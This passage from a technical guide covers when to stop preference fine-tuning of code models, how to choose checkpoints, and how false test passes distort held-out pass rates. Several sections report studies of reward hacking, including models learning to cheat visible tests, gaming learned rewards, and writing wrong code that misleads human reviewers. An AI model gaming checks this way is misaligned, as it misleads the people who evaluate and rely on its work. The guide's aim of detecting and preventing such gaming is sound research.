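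Some plots will have no peak. If the preferences concern readability or helpfulness, pass@1 may fall from the start, as it apparently did on Codeforces in DeepSeek's helpfulness run. The budget then depends on how much correctness the developer will give up for the other qualities. If the developer will accept a loss of up to one percentage point in pass@1, the budget is the largest KL distance at which the measured loss, plus a margin for its standard error, stays below one point.

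In the final run, the developer can use the budget as a target for an adaptive penalty or as a threshold on the logged KL. Either way, the run still needs the pass@1 check, because it may follow a different path from the pilots and lose more skill over the same nine nats. The budget gives a rough idea of when to expect trouble and check more often, but the developer has to use the pass rate to decide whether to wait, stop or go back to an earlier checkpoint.

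## Stopping rules and the choice of checkpoint

Developers use the held-out pass rate to decide when to end a run and which saved checkpoint to keep. As long as the checkpoints are on disk, running too long wastes only compute, because the developer can go back to an earlier one. Stopping too soon may miss a later improvement. It therefore makes sense to wait a little before stopping and to choose the checkpoint more carefully than the stopping point.

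### The procedure

Before the run, the developer chooses how often to check, how many checks in a row can go by without a new best score before training stops (the patience), how much better a checkpoint must score to count as an improvement (the margin), the lowest acceptable pass rate (the floor), and the rule for choosing the final checkpoint.

1. Measure the starting model's pass@1 on the stopping set.
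2. Train for one interval, such as 100 steps, save a checkpoint and measure its pass@1 on the same problems.
3. Compare it, problem by problem, with the starting model and with the best checkpoint so far.
4. If it beats the best by more than the margin, make it the new best and set the counter to zero. Otherwise, add one to the counter.
5. Go back to step 2 unless the counter has reached the patience or the pass rate is clearly below the floor.
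6. Before ending the run, test the best and the latest checkpoints again with fresh samples.
7. Apply the choice rule to the saved checkpoints and load the one it gives.
8. Test that checkpoint and the starting model once on the final-report set, with more samples per problem.

A reasonable margin is one standard error of the paired comparison, about 0.8 points for 500 problems with eight samples each. If the reward and the answer length become unstable, as in the SkyworkRM collapse, the developer should stop training immediately.

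If the final-report set shows no gain, the developer shouldn't try the next-best checkpoint on it, because using that set to choose a checkpoint turns it into a second stopping set. It is better to keep the starting model, or to find out what went wrong and start a new run.

### How long to wait

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated a platform on which many customers train models on shared processors. In 60% of the simulated RLHF jobs, quality peaked 55 to 75% of the way through and then fell. In the other 40%, it rose until the end, with some noise. The paper's rule ended a job after two consecutive falls in the held-out score and kept the best checkpoint. It caught 99.3% of the declining jobs, with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. Stopping every RLHF job at a fixed point, either 50% or 65% of the way through, had a false-alarm rate of 64.5%. Stopping when the training loss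 levelled off caught only 38.3% of the declining jobs and often ended healthy ones, because the loss levels off in both kinds of job.

The 1.5% is probably too optimistic for real runs, which often stop improving, whereas every healthy run in the simulation kept improving. On a flat run the order of the scores is random, so any three consecutive scores have a one in six chance of being in falling order. Over eight checks, the chance of seeing two consecutive falls at least once is 67%, and the chance of seeing three is 17%. Stopping a flat run does little harm, but two consecutive falls are weak evidence of a decline.

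The *EvalStop* rule also compares each score only with the previous one, so a brief recovery during a long decline resets its count. Counting the checks since the best score avoids this.

In the simulation, the rule saved 24% of the planned compute with a check after every 5% of the run, about 10% with checks every 15%, and less than 1% with checks every 30%. With checks every 15%, a patience of four or more checks ended almost no jobs early, presumably because most had finished by then. In reinforcement learning, a check takes little compute compared with 50 training steps, so a developer could check every 50 steps and stop after three or four checks without a new best.

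### Four choice rules on one run

The table shows an invented run with a check every 100 steps. The last column shows the share of people who prefer the checkpoint's answers to new requests over the starting model's.

| Checkpoint | Proxy reward | Pass@1 (%) | Preferred to the start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0 | 42.0 | – |
| 1 | 0.8 | 44.0 | 55 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 45.4 | 59 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 46.3 | 62 |
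| 4 | 3.0 | 46.0 | 65 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 46.9 | 67 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 45.1 | 69 |
| 7 | 4.2 | 41.6 | 71 |
| 8 | 4.4 | 39.4 | 72 |

Each of four common rules leads to a different checkpoint.

| Rule | Checkpoint kept |
|---|---|
| Highest pass@1 | 5 |
| Earliest checkpoint within one standard error of the highest pass@1 | 3 |
| Last checkpoint before the gap between proxy reward and pass rate widens | 2 |
| Most preferred checkpoint whose pass@1 is at most one point below the start | 7 |

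**Highest pass@1** is the simplest rule, but checkpoints 3, 4 and 5 lie within 0.9 points of each other, so the choice between them is mostly luck. The rule can also mislead when more training follows. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that longer supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Base raised pass@1 but made the model worse after later reinforcement learning. Peak pass@10 fell from 80.6% to 48.1%, averaged over three random seeds, and the checkpoint with the highest pass@1 did worse than less-trained ones with every seed. The longer-trained models wrote such similar answers to each problem that GRPO had little to compare.

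**The earliest checkpoint within one standard error** of the best pass@1 has a pass@1 that is lower by at most a small and uncertain amount. It has also moved less from the starting model and had less training in which to exploit flaws in the reward. It is a good choice if the aim is correctness. But this run was meant to improve preferences, and choosing the earlier checkpoint lowers the preference share from 67% to 62%.

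The **widening-gap rule** needs a conversion rate between reward points and percentage points of pass@1. Between the start and checkpoint 1, the reward rose by 0.8 and pass@1 by 2.0 points, a rate of 2.5 percentage points per reward point. At that rate, the reward at checkpoint 3 corresponds to a gain of 6.0 points in pass@1. The actual gain is 4.3, and the gap of 1.7 exceeds two standard errors, so the rule selects checkpoint 2. If the developer instead estimates the rate from the first two checkpoints, it is about 2.1, and the rule selects checkpoint 3. If the developer counts one reward point as one percentage point, the rule selects checkpoint 6.

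Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that the gap changes with the proxy's units and recommends reporting both scores separately. A gap can also widen without any loss in performance. In one example from the paper, a prompt change raised the share of explanations that a language-model judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. A widening gap is therefore a good reason to read some programs or check more often, but a poor basis for choosing a checkpoint.

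**The most preferred checkpoint within a tolerance** fits the purpose of preference optimization best, because it maximizes what the developer wants from the run while limiting how far correctness can fall. Applied mechanically, though, this rule selects checkpoint 7, which is a bad choice here. With 500 comparisons, each preference share has a standard error of about two points, so checkpoint 7's lead over checkpoint 6 could easily be chance. However, checkpoint 7's pass@1 is 3.5 points lower, which is more than four standard errors.

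Requiring good evidence that the loss is within the tolerance solves this. Checkpoint 7 is 0.4 points below the start, and adding 1.64 standard errors gives a possible loss of 1.7 points, which is over the limit. Checkpoint 6 passes easily and would be the most sensible choice in this run, although none of the four rules in its simple form selects it.

The stopping rule has to suit the rule for choosing a checkpoint. With a margin of 0.8 points and a patience of two, the run would have ended at checkpoint 5, because neither checkpoint 4 nor checkpoint 5 beats checkpoint 3 by that margin. A developer who plans to choose the checkpoint with the best preference score among those within a pass@1 tolerance should let the run continue until pass@1 nears the lowest value the tolerance allows.

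### The tolerance is a choice of values

A developer can use the standard error to estimate how likely it is that pass@1 fell by less than one point. Whether a one-point fall is acceptable depends on how much failures harm users and how much users value the other qualities.

A one-point fall in the pass rate means one more failure in every 100 requests. Suppose each extra failure wastes 20 minutes of the user's time, and clearer code saves 10 seconds of reading on each request. Over 100 requests, the user loses 20 minutes and saves about 17, which is nearly even. The clearer model is better if users notice failures immediately and ask again, but even a tenth of a point may be too much if the failures are subtle and end up in a payment system.

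DeepSeek made such a choice with the language-consistency reward, which had slightly lowered the coding score of its 7-billion-parameter test model. It kept the reward for R1, on both reasoning and general prompts, because people find reasoning in one language easier to read. Users who read the reasoning probably benefit, but those who only run the code get the small loss in coding performance without that benefit.

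The choice of baseline matters as much as the size of the tolerance. In the invented run, a tolerance of one point below the starting model allows checkpoint 7, which has lost the entire gain in correctness. A tolerance of one point below the best checkpoint would allow only checkpoints 3, 4 and 5, of which checkpoint 5 is the most preferred. The starting model is the natural baseline if users already have it and would notice what they lose, but the best checkpoint is better if the developer could ship that one instead.

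A single tolerance can also hide a loss that affects some users, for example if the model improves on exercises but gets worse at code that handles passwords. A developer who cares about particular users or tasks can set separate minimum scores for them. Writing the tolerance down before the run also helps, because the developer may be tempted to adjust it afterwards to fit a favourite checkpoint.

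### Why the winner looks too good

The best checkpoint score on the stopping set is usually inflated by luck, and the inflation grows with the number of checkpoints compared. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their measurements have independent standard errors of one point, the highest-scoring one will on average look 1.9 points better than it is. This bias is 1.4 points with eight checkpoints and 0.6 with two.

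The bias is smaller when the checkpoints are tested on the same problems, because an easy set raises all their scores and doesn't affect which one scores highest. In the 500-problem check, the standard error of 0.8 points for a difference corresponds to about 0.6 points of independent noise in each checkpoint's score. With that much noise, the best of 20 equal checkpoints would look about 1.1 points better than the others. The bias shrinks further if one checkpoint is truly far ahead.

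Choosing the highest-scoring of several equally good checkpoints is harmless, but its score tends to overstate its quality. If errors are independent and one point each, a method with 20 saved checkpoints will seem to beat an equally good method with five by 0.7 points on average, because it had more chances at a high score. Measuring the chosen checkpoint on the final-report set removes this bias.

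The same luck can make a flat run seem to decline. After eight checks on a flat run, the best score so far is about 0.85 points too high, so the ninth checkpoint will on average look that much worse even though the model is no worse. Retesting the best checkpoint with fresh samples, as in step 6, removes most of this luck, but not the part that comes from the checkpoint happening to suit these particular problems.

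Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. In a single planned comparison, a fall of two standard errors, or 1.6 points, is a fairly safe sign of a real decline. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% across eight checks, a simple correction divides the 5% by eight, which raises the required fall to about 2.7 standard errors, or 2.2 points. This is somewhat too strict, since neighbouring checks give similar results, but it gives the right order of magnitude.

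Reusing the stopping set across runs causes a slower version of the same problem. After each run, the developer changes the data or the penalty weight and keeps whatever raised the score, so the settings gradually adapt to those 500 problems even though the model never trains on them. The settings also adapt to the final-report set if the developer checks it after every run. To limit this, the developer can periodically replace part of both sets with newer problems, and can use the final-report set only for models that might be released.

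Two runs that differ only in random seed can peak at different steps, so "stop at step 500" is a finding about one run. To evaluate a training method, the developer should apply the whole procedure separately to each seed and average the results on the final-report set. Reporting only the best of three equally good seeds would inflate the score by about 0.85 of the standard deviation between seeds. Someone who needs only one good model can reasonably pick the best seed, provided its reported score comes from problems not used to choose it.

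### How developers choose in practice

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of checkpoint selection for a code product. The model suggests edits while a programmer types, and its training reward comes from a language model that grades each suggestion as good or bad. The team tested a checkpoint every 100 steps on 19 hand-picked cases that earlier versions had got wrong. Around promising checkpoints they tested more often, for example every 10 steps. The checkpoints that passed went through four larger benchmarks, then trials within the team, then randomized experiments with users. The two models they released came from steps 690 and 590 of their runs.

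Nineteen cases are few for such a fine search. If a checkpoint had a 90% chance of passing each case, it would pass all 19 about 14% of the time. Among ten such checkpoints, at least one would get a perfect score about 77% of the time. But both runs had a stretch of consecutive checkpoints with at least 18 passes, which is harder to attribute to luck. The later stages also protect against choosing a checkpoint that scored well by chance.

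The 19 cases work better as a filter for known faults than as a measure of quality. Among nine later candidates, the score on these cases had almost no correlation (about 0.1) with how much suggested code users kept. Gong and colleagues warn that their published results for the released models come from the same user experiments they used to select those models, which can inflate the effects. They did 208 reinforcement learning runs and tested 24 candidates on users.

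Their acceptance rule resembles the choice by preference within a tolerance. A candidate had to achieve its intended improvement without a statistically significant loss on any of several guardrail measures, and they delayed a release if the results were too uncertain to rule out a loss. They still made exceptions, such as when every checkpoint of the second model duplicated code in one of the 19 cases. They judged the fault minor and accepted it because the model had become better at filling in missing code, with its pass rate on gaps of several lines rising from 75.9% to 82.3%.

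*Turbo Harness* (2026), which describes training a model to adapt the software around a coding agent, adds an exclusion to the rule of choosing the checkpoint with the highest pass rate. The validation set was 99 issues from SWE-bench Verified. In one run, step 60 had the highest pass rate, 52.5%, but the developers excluded it because the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, had fallen to 0.066, compared with about 0.45 to 0.59 at steps 10 to 50. They kept step 10, at 49.5%. The difference is three issues in a single run, so the pass rate gave no real reason to prefer step 60, and the loss of variety was a reasonable ground for rejecting it. Such exclusions are safest when the developer writes them down in advance, because nearly any checkpoint has some unusual measurement that could justify dropping it.

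DeepSeek used a fixed schedule. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, preference rewards and general instruction data were added only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage. Fixed stopping points did badly in the *EvalStop* simulation, where runs peaked at different times, but DeepSeek had evidence about its own reward model from the 700-step helpfulness run. The paper does not report how the model would have scored after 200 or 800 steps of preference rewards, so outsiders cannot tell whether 400 was a good choice, and a developer with a different reward model has no reason to copy it.

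Coding prompts also kept their test-based reward throughout those 400 steps, alongside the preference rewards used for other prompts, so a loss of coding skill would have lowered the model's reward. This may have protected R1 as much as the short schedule did.

### Early stopping in theory

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) works out when to stop optimizing a proxy reward if the true reward is unknown but not too different from the proxy. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

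A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation. Average reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of frequencies, and training moves the policy in the direction of the proxy reward. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's, the true reward rises too. But frequencies can't fall below zero, so the policy eventually reaches a boundary and has to turn and move along it. The proxy reward then rises more slowly, and the true reward may start to fall.

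Suppose the true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy, and the next step of training is at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy. In the worst case, the step is at an angle $\varphi + \theta$ to the true reward, and the true reward falls if this exceeds 90 degrees. That happens when $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. Since $\cos\varphi$ is the proxy's gain per unit of distance, as a fraction of the largest possible gain, the rule is to stop when

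$$\frac{\text{proxy gain in the next step}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta \times \text{largest possible gain per unit of distance}$$

Training should stop once the proxy's rate of increase falls below half its maximum if $\theta$ is 30 degrees, or below 17% of its maximum if $\theta$ is 10 degrees.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids in which an agent looks for a goal. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization of the proxy increased. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle might fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising.

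For a code model, nobody can list the probability of every possible program, and the angle $\theta$ is unknown. If the developer's estimate of $\theta$ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. With a held-out check, the developer can see whether correctness is falling and doesn't have to assume the worst. The theory is more relevant to qualities that the check doesn't cover, such as whether explanations are honest. If the proxy reward is barely rising while the model keeps moving away from the reference, the remaining gain is small, and there is more reason to fear that it comes at the expense of something else.

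### Stopping or repairing the reward

Stopping does not fix the faulty reward. When pass@1 peaks, the reward's errors are starting to do as much harm as its useful part does good, so the model has probably already learned some unwanted behavior. With a better reward, pass@1 could peak later and higher.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, compared stopping training with several repairs. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school mathematics problems, and the reward was the log-probability that the model itself, acting as judge, would answer "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as fast as with a reward based on the true answers. When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions came to contain many empty assurances, such as "the only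 logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

The paper notes that stopping early based on validation accuracy would prevent the collapse but leave the underlying weakness in place. Averaging the verdicts of four different judges made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found phrases that most of the judges accepted. Giving the judge the true answer for 10% of the prompts kept accuracy stable. With true answers for only 1%, accuracy slipped slightly.

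For code, the equivalent would be to show the judge the test results on a small share of the training problems. This takes little effort and is worth trying before more elaborate repairs. But a wrong number is much easier to recognize than a subtle bug, so 1% may well be too little for programs.

**Mixing in a test-based reward** is the most direct fix when coding problems with tests are available. It helps both when the reward model misjudges code and when preference training erodes coding skill as a side effect. The developer has to choose how to weight the two rewards, and weak tests introduce their own errors.

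**Retraining the reward model** suits qualities that tests can't measure. The developer has people compare answers from checkpoints after the peak, where the old reward model often overrates answers, and adds the comparisons to the reward model's training data. The answers must come from training problems, because using the stopping set would train the new reward model on the same problems used to check it. This repair costs the most, and the language model may learn to exploit new errors in the new reward model, so the developer still needs the check.

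Whatever the repair, the developer should go back to an earlier checkpoint before applying it. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems and rewarded it for being certain of its own output. With one such reward, accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps and then declined. With another, it was down to 9.3% by step 200. They also switched from this second reward to a test-based one at different points and trained for 40 more steps:

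| Switch to the test-based reward | Accuracy on LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|
| From the beginning | 15.4 |
| At step 50 | 15.1 |
| At step 80 | 12.5 |
| At step 105 | 12.0 |

By step 90, answers had shrunk from over 7,000 tokens to under 1,000, and the model had lost most of the variety that reinforcement learning selects from. Training for more than 40 steps might have restored some of it. The late switch also did less damage with another certainty reward, reaching 14.2% compared with 14.6% for the earlier switch. Still, Jin and colleagues found the earlier switch better with all four rewards they tried, and loading an old checkpoint requires no extra training.

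**Averaging checkpoints** means averaging the parameters of several saved models to make a new one. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints can cancel some of the random movement between them. Averaging the starting model with a late checkpoint may keep part of the preference gain while recovering some of the lost correctness, and the developer can try several proportions without further training. Neither benefit is guaranteed, because a network's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its parameters. Each average is also another candidate to score on the stopping set, so trying ten averages adds to the selection bias just as ten more checkpoints would.

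## When the tests are incomplete

The pass rate on a held-out check is only as reliable as the tests behind it. A wrong program that the tests accept is a false pass, and a correct program that they reject is a false fail. If $t$ is the true share of correct programs, $a$ the share of wrong programs that pass and $b$ the share of correct programs that fail, the measured pass rate is

$$m = t(1-b) + (1-t)\,a$$

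Suppose training continues too long and the true rate falls from 36% to 30%, while the tests never fail a correct program. If 5% of wrong programs pass throughout, the measured rate falls from 39.2% to 33.5% and the developer sees the decline. But if the share of wrong programs that pass rises from 5% to 15% over the same period, the measured rate rises from 39.2% to 40.5%, so the developer sees a small improvement and keeps training.

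### Constant errors and growing errors

The formula can also be written as $m = a + t(1-a-b)$. As long as $a$ and $b$ stay constant and add up to less than 1, the measured curve peaks at the same checkpoint as the true one. It is also shifted and flatter, which makes a decline somewhat harder to detect. With 5% false passes and 10% false fails, the measured rate falls by 5.1 points when the true rate falls by six.

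A rising false-pass rate is more dangerous, because even a small increase can hide a real fall in correctness. In the example, the six-point fall disappears from the test results once the false-pass rate reaches 13.1%. A two-point fall, from 36% to 34%, disappears at 7.9%. Sampling more programs doesn't help, because the same wrong program passes the same tests every time.

The false-pass rate can rise even when the tests stay the same, because it depends on which wrong programs the model writes. Almost any test catches a program that crashes on ordinary input, but most tests miss one that fails only on an empty list. If training replaces the first kind of error with the second, the measured pass rate rises even though the model writes no more correct programs than before.

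### Rewarding the two easiest tests

In one experiment, human reviewers accepted more wrong programs after the model was trained. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model with PPO on APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with about 34 tests each. They wanted a reward that resembled human checking. In a pilot study, their reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, defined as the two that programs from the starting model passed most often. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between reviewers and higher than the 0.49 for the full test results.

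Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then judged programs the model wrote before and after training, on 250 problems. They had ten minutes per program, could run it on tests of their own, and didn't know which model had written it. Their approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, while the share of correct programs barely changed. On problems that both models got wrong, the students accepted 29.6% of the starting model's programs and 47.9% of the trained model's. The students' overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, although they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

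False passes alone can explain most of the extra approval. The starting model solves about 35% of the problems, so about 65% of its programs are wrong. An 18.3-point rise in the false-pass rate on those programs adds about 12 points of approval.

The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of a reviewer's tests, whereas the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The reviewers' tests were not used in training, but they resembled the tests that were. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so reviewers had to rely on running them rather than reading them. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests, while the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests.

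Wen and colleagues also ran a version that rewarded programs only for passing all the APPS tests. Correctness improved, and the reviewers' false-pass rate rose much less. So PPO could improve this model's programs, and the two-test reward seems to have prevented that improvement.

A later replication attempt by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, raises doubts about the paper, though mostly about its other half, on questions about long texts. They found that in those experiments the reward model was never given the text and the model being trained was usually given too little of it to answer. When they fixed this and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared.

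Chandna and colleagues did not retrain on APPS or repeat the human study, but they found that the training code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have favored dense code, which could explain some of the loss of readability and some of the reviewers' errors. It doesn't explain the missing gain in correctness well, because the run with the full tests presumably had the same limit and did improve. The APPS result still counts as evidence, but the size of the effect on reviewers is uncertain.

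### A weak test suite that did little damage

The result was much milder in Zhang's comparison, described earlier, which used either MBPP's original tests or a much larger set as the reward. Zhang set the analysis and a tolerance of 1.5 points before seeing any data, then trained with five random seeds per reward for 400 steps. The gap on new problems was small, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. Models trained with either reward improved on the starting model.

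The share of false passes among rewarded programs barely changed during that run, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. If a fixed share of all passes is false, the measured pass rate is the true rate multiplied by a constant, so both peak at the same checkpoint. If the held-out problems had behaved like the training problems, a developer would have chosen about the same checkpoint even with the original tests. Zhang also trained two other small models for 800 steps and again saw no growth in the share of false passes, although for one of them the experiment could easily have missed a moderate rise.

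The untrained models already seem to have written these wrong programs. Zhang sampled them for 11 recurring errors and found that, among wrong programs that passed the original tests, 9 of the errors were at least as common before training as after it. Training had little means of favoring these programs over correct ones, because GRPO gives both the same reward when they appear in the same group. However, in about 12% of the groups with any passing program, every passing program was wrong, so training reinforced only wrong code there. This did not measurably lower average performance over 400 steps on models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

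### Cheating that takes over and cheating that hardly starts

A false pass can come from an ordinary bug that the tests miss or from code written to get around the task. Khalifa and colleagues studied the second kind with Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle in which a model can gain reward without solving the puzzle. They train the model on the visible test result and use a separate calculation, withheld from training, to check whether it solved the original puzzle.

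With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle despite the flawed reward. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned those six on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model. They had kept every solution that passed the visible test, including the 1.2% of cheating examples mentioned earlier. When reinforcement learning resumed, most of the larger models began to cheat within about 100 steps, and their true reward stalled or fell as the visible reward rose. Llama 3.1-8B still hardly ever cheated. Smaller models began to cheat earlier when cheating examples made up a larger share of a fixed total.

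*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes an attempt to get models to cheat on about 750 coding problems, each with a deliberately flawed check and a secure one. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to. Much of the difference between the two checks' results came from genuine attempts with bugs that passed the flawed check because it wasn't thorough enough.

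The result depended on the model family. After fine-tuning on 13 kinds of exploit, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of 13 new kinds when asked to look. Without being asked, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% and Qwen3 fewer than 5%. A later EleutherAI model card, for *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, helps explain the slow learning. The standard Qwen3-8B found an exploit in only 0.9% of samples, even when the prompt asked for one and described the flawed check. At that rate, a group of eight samples has about a 7% chance of containing an exploit, and the chance is presumably lower without the request.

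The opposite happened in an experiment with a learned reward. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained three models with PPO on coding tasks that they could either solve or game. GPT-4 judged whether a program was gaming the task, and held-out tests supplied pass@1. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Training | Programs gaming the task (%) | Pass@1 on held-out tests (%) |
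|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| PPO | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| PPO with an auditor | 18.4 | 38.4 |

The auditor is a small network that takes the reward model's internal activations and estimates how likely a program is to be genuine. Beigi and colleagues trained it against a second model whose task was to get high rewards without being detected. They then multiplied each reward by a power of the auditor's estimate, so programs with low estimates received little reward. On 500 genuine and 500 gamed answers, all with high rewards, the reward model's average score was 0.91 for the genuine answers and 0.89 for the gamed ones. The auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21.

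The paper is inconsistent about how much harm the gaming did. Its discussion of the training curves describes true performance on code as collapsing below the starting model's, but its table shows pass@1 rising by 5.5 points under plain PPO. The curves may use a different measure. If the table is right, gamed programs mostly replaced programs that failed without gaming, and a developer watching pass@1 on the held-out tests would have seen no reason to stop. Visible tests could have been far more misleading, because the measured pass rate could have reached 94% if every gamed program had passed them.

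### Why the results differ

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes produces, so whether a model learns to write a given kind of wrong program depends largely on how often it already does. An untrained Qwen3 model almost never finds EleutherAI's exploits, so there is little to reinforce. In Countdown-Code, most models lacked the behavior until a few fine-tuning examples supplied it. Wen and colleagues' model did not need to discover an exploit, because programs that work on easy inputs and fail on hard ones are common in any model's output, and the two-test reward reinforced them from the first step.

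It also matters how easily a wrong program can pass the tests. This is very easy when there are only two tests, chosen from 34 for being easy. MBPP's problems are short functions, and three tests catch most errors on most of them. On 173 of Zhang's training problems, only 2.1% of rewarded programs were false passes, compared with 45.9% on the other 77.

The pattern of errors may matter more than the overall error rate. Zhang cites experiments by Plesner and colleagues in which randomly flipping up to 15% of verdicts did little harm, since random errors average out. Real tests instead make consistent errors, passing the same wrong answers each time. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, which Zhang also cites, false passes of this kind led to anything from a plateau to a collapse.

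Small models, short problems and short runs probably also make the harm look smaller. In *SpecBench*, a benchmark of large programming tasks, the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests widened by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. Zhang's result therefore provides little evidence about tasks that large.

False passes on the training problems affect the decision about when to stop only if the model also gets false passes on the held-out problems. A shortcut that works on one training problem doesn't raise the held-out pass rate, but a general habit, such as handling only the obvious inputs, raises it if the held-out tests also try only obvious inputs. The risk is therefore greatest when the held-out tests come from the same source as the tests used for the reward, or are written in the same style.

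### Auditing a sample of the passes

A developer can find out whether the false-pass rate is growing without improving the whole test suite. In the opening example, false passes make up 3.2 of the 39.2 points at the first checkpoint and 10.5 of the 40.5 points at the second, or 8% and 26% of all passes. If the developer closely examines 100 passing programs from each checkpoint, each from a different problem, about 8 from the first and 26 from the second will turn out to be wrong. The standard error of that difference is about five points, so chance is unlikely to explain an 18-point gap. Subtracting the false passes from the measured pass rates gives the true rates of 36% and 30%.

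Examining the programs closely can mean running a much larger set of tests, comparing each program's output with a reference solution's on many inputs, or having an experienced programmer read the code. The examiner shouldn't know which checkpoint a program came from. A quick human review isn't enough, given the students' error rates.

Extra tests can also give wrong results. Zhang audited 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original MBPP tests but failed the extra ones, and judged only 48% of them to be wrong. The rest included correct programs rejected by faulty tests, as well as failures caused by invalid test inputs, differences in convention and time-outs. Without the audit, the developer would have counted about twice as many wrong programs in this group as there were.

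Published estimates for larger tasks vary widely with the method. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model try to write wrong patches (proposed changes to the code) that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Patches that behaved differently from the reference fix passed the tests in 22.4% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 and 57.8% with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model had seen part of the reference fix, and without it the Sonnet 5.5 rate fell to 32.0%. Some of these patches may be valid alternatives to the reference fix. The rates were 8.2% and 21.8% when only differences on inputs described in the issue were counted.

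These figures show how many tasks a determined attacker could exploit, and ordinary false-pass rates may be far lower. Rajan also examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on the DeepSWE leaderboard and confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts. The two audits used different models and standards of proof, and Rajan's figure is a lower bound, so a developer can't rely on a published false-pass rate. Comparing early and late checkpoints by the same method is safer, because a method that is somewhat too strict or too lenient will usually err the same way on both.

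Rajan found wrong programs in fine-tuning data as well. A model reviewed 873 fine-tuning examples for SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent, and judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes that had passed their tests. Most data pipelines filter by test results, as Khalifa and colleagues did, so they also keep any cheating that passes the tests.

### Adding tests that are themselves correct

Incomplete test suites need more tests, especially for edge cases and large inputs. Language models can write them quickly, but many of those tests are wrong. In Rajan's audit, a model wrote tests meant to block known wrong patches. Of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the correct patch. Adding such tests to a check would stop some wrong code from passing but would also make correct code fail. Common causes of the bad tests included wrong import paths and assertions that contradicted the function's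 documentation.

Having another model approve the tests doesn't solve this. In 30 of the 61 decidable cases where a model judge labeled a test as blocking a wrong patch, running the test showed that the label was wrong. In one run, the judge marked seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired, but only one of them was.

A sound procedure runs every new test at least twice, checking that it passes on a known correct solution and fails on the wrong program it is supposed to catch. A test that crashes or doesn't run counts as a failure. Rajan's later pipeline used this rule and produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes. Gaps can remain even after extensive repair. SWE-bench Pro V2's maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, and Rajan's attacker still found exploitable tests in 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

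Developers should first fix the tests for the problems where they are weakest, which can be identified before training. For each problem, Zhang sampled 16 programs from the starting model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra ones. This share predicted where false passes would occur in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Fixing the tests for the 18 worst of the 250 problems would have removed about half of the false passes.

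If the developer adds tests in the middle of a run by looking for bugs in the latest checkpoint's programs, the new tests will catch that checkpoint's characteristic mistakes but miss those of earlier checkpoints. The latest checkpoint will then seem to have declined even if it hasn't. To avoid this, the developer should base the new tests on wrong programs drawn equally from every checkpoint. The developer can then rerun all the saved programs on the new suite, which takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate them again.

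### Correct programs that fail

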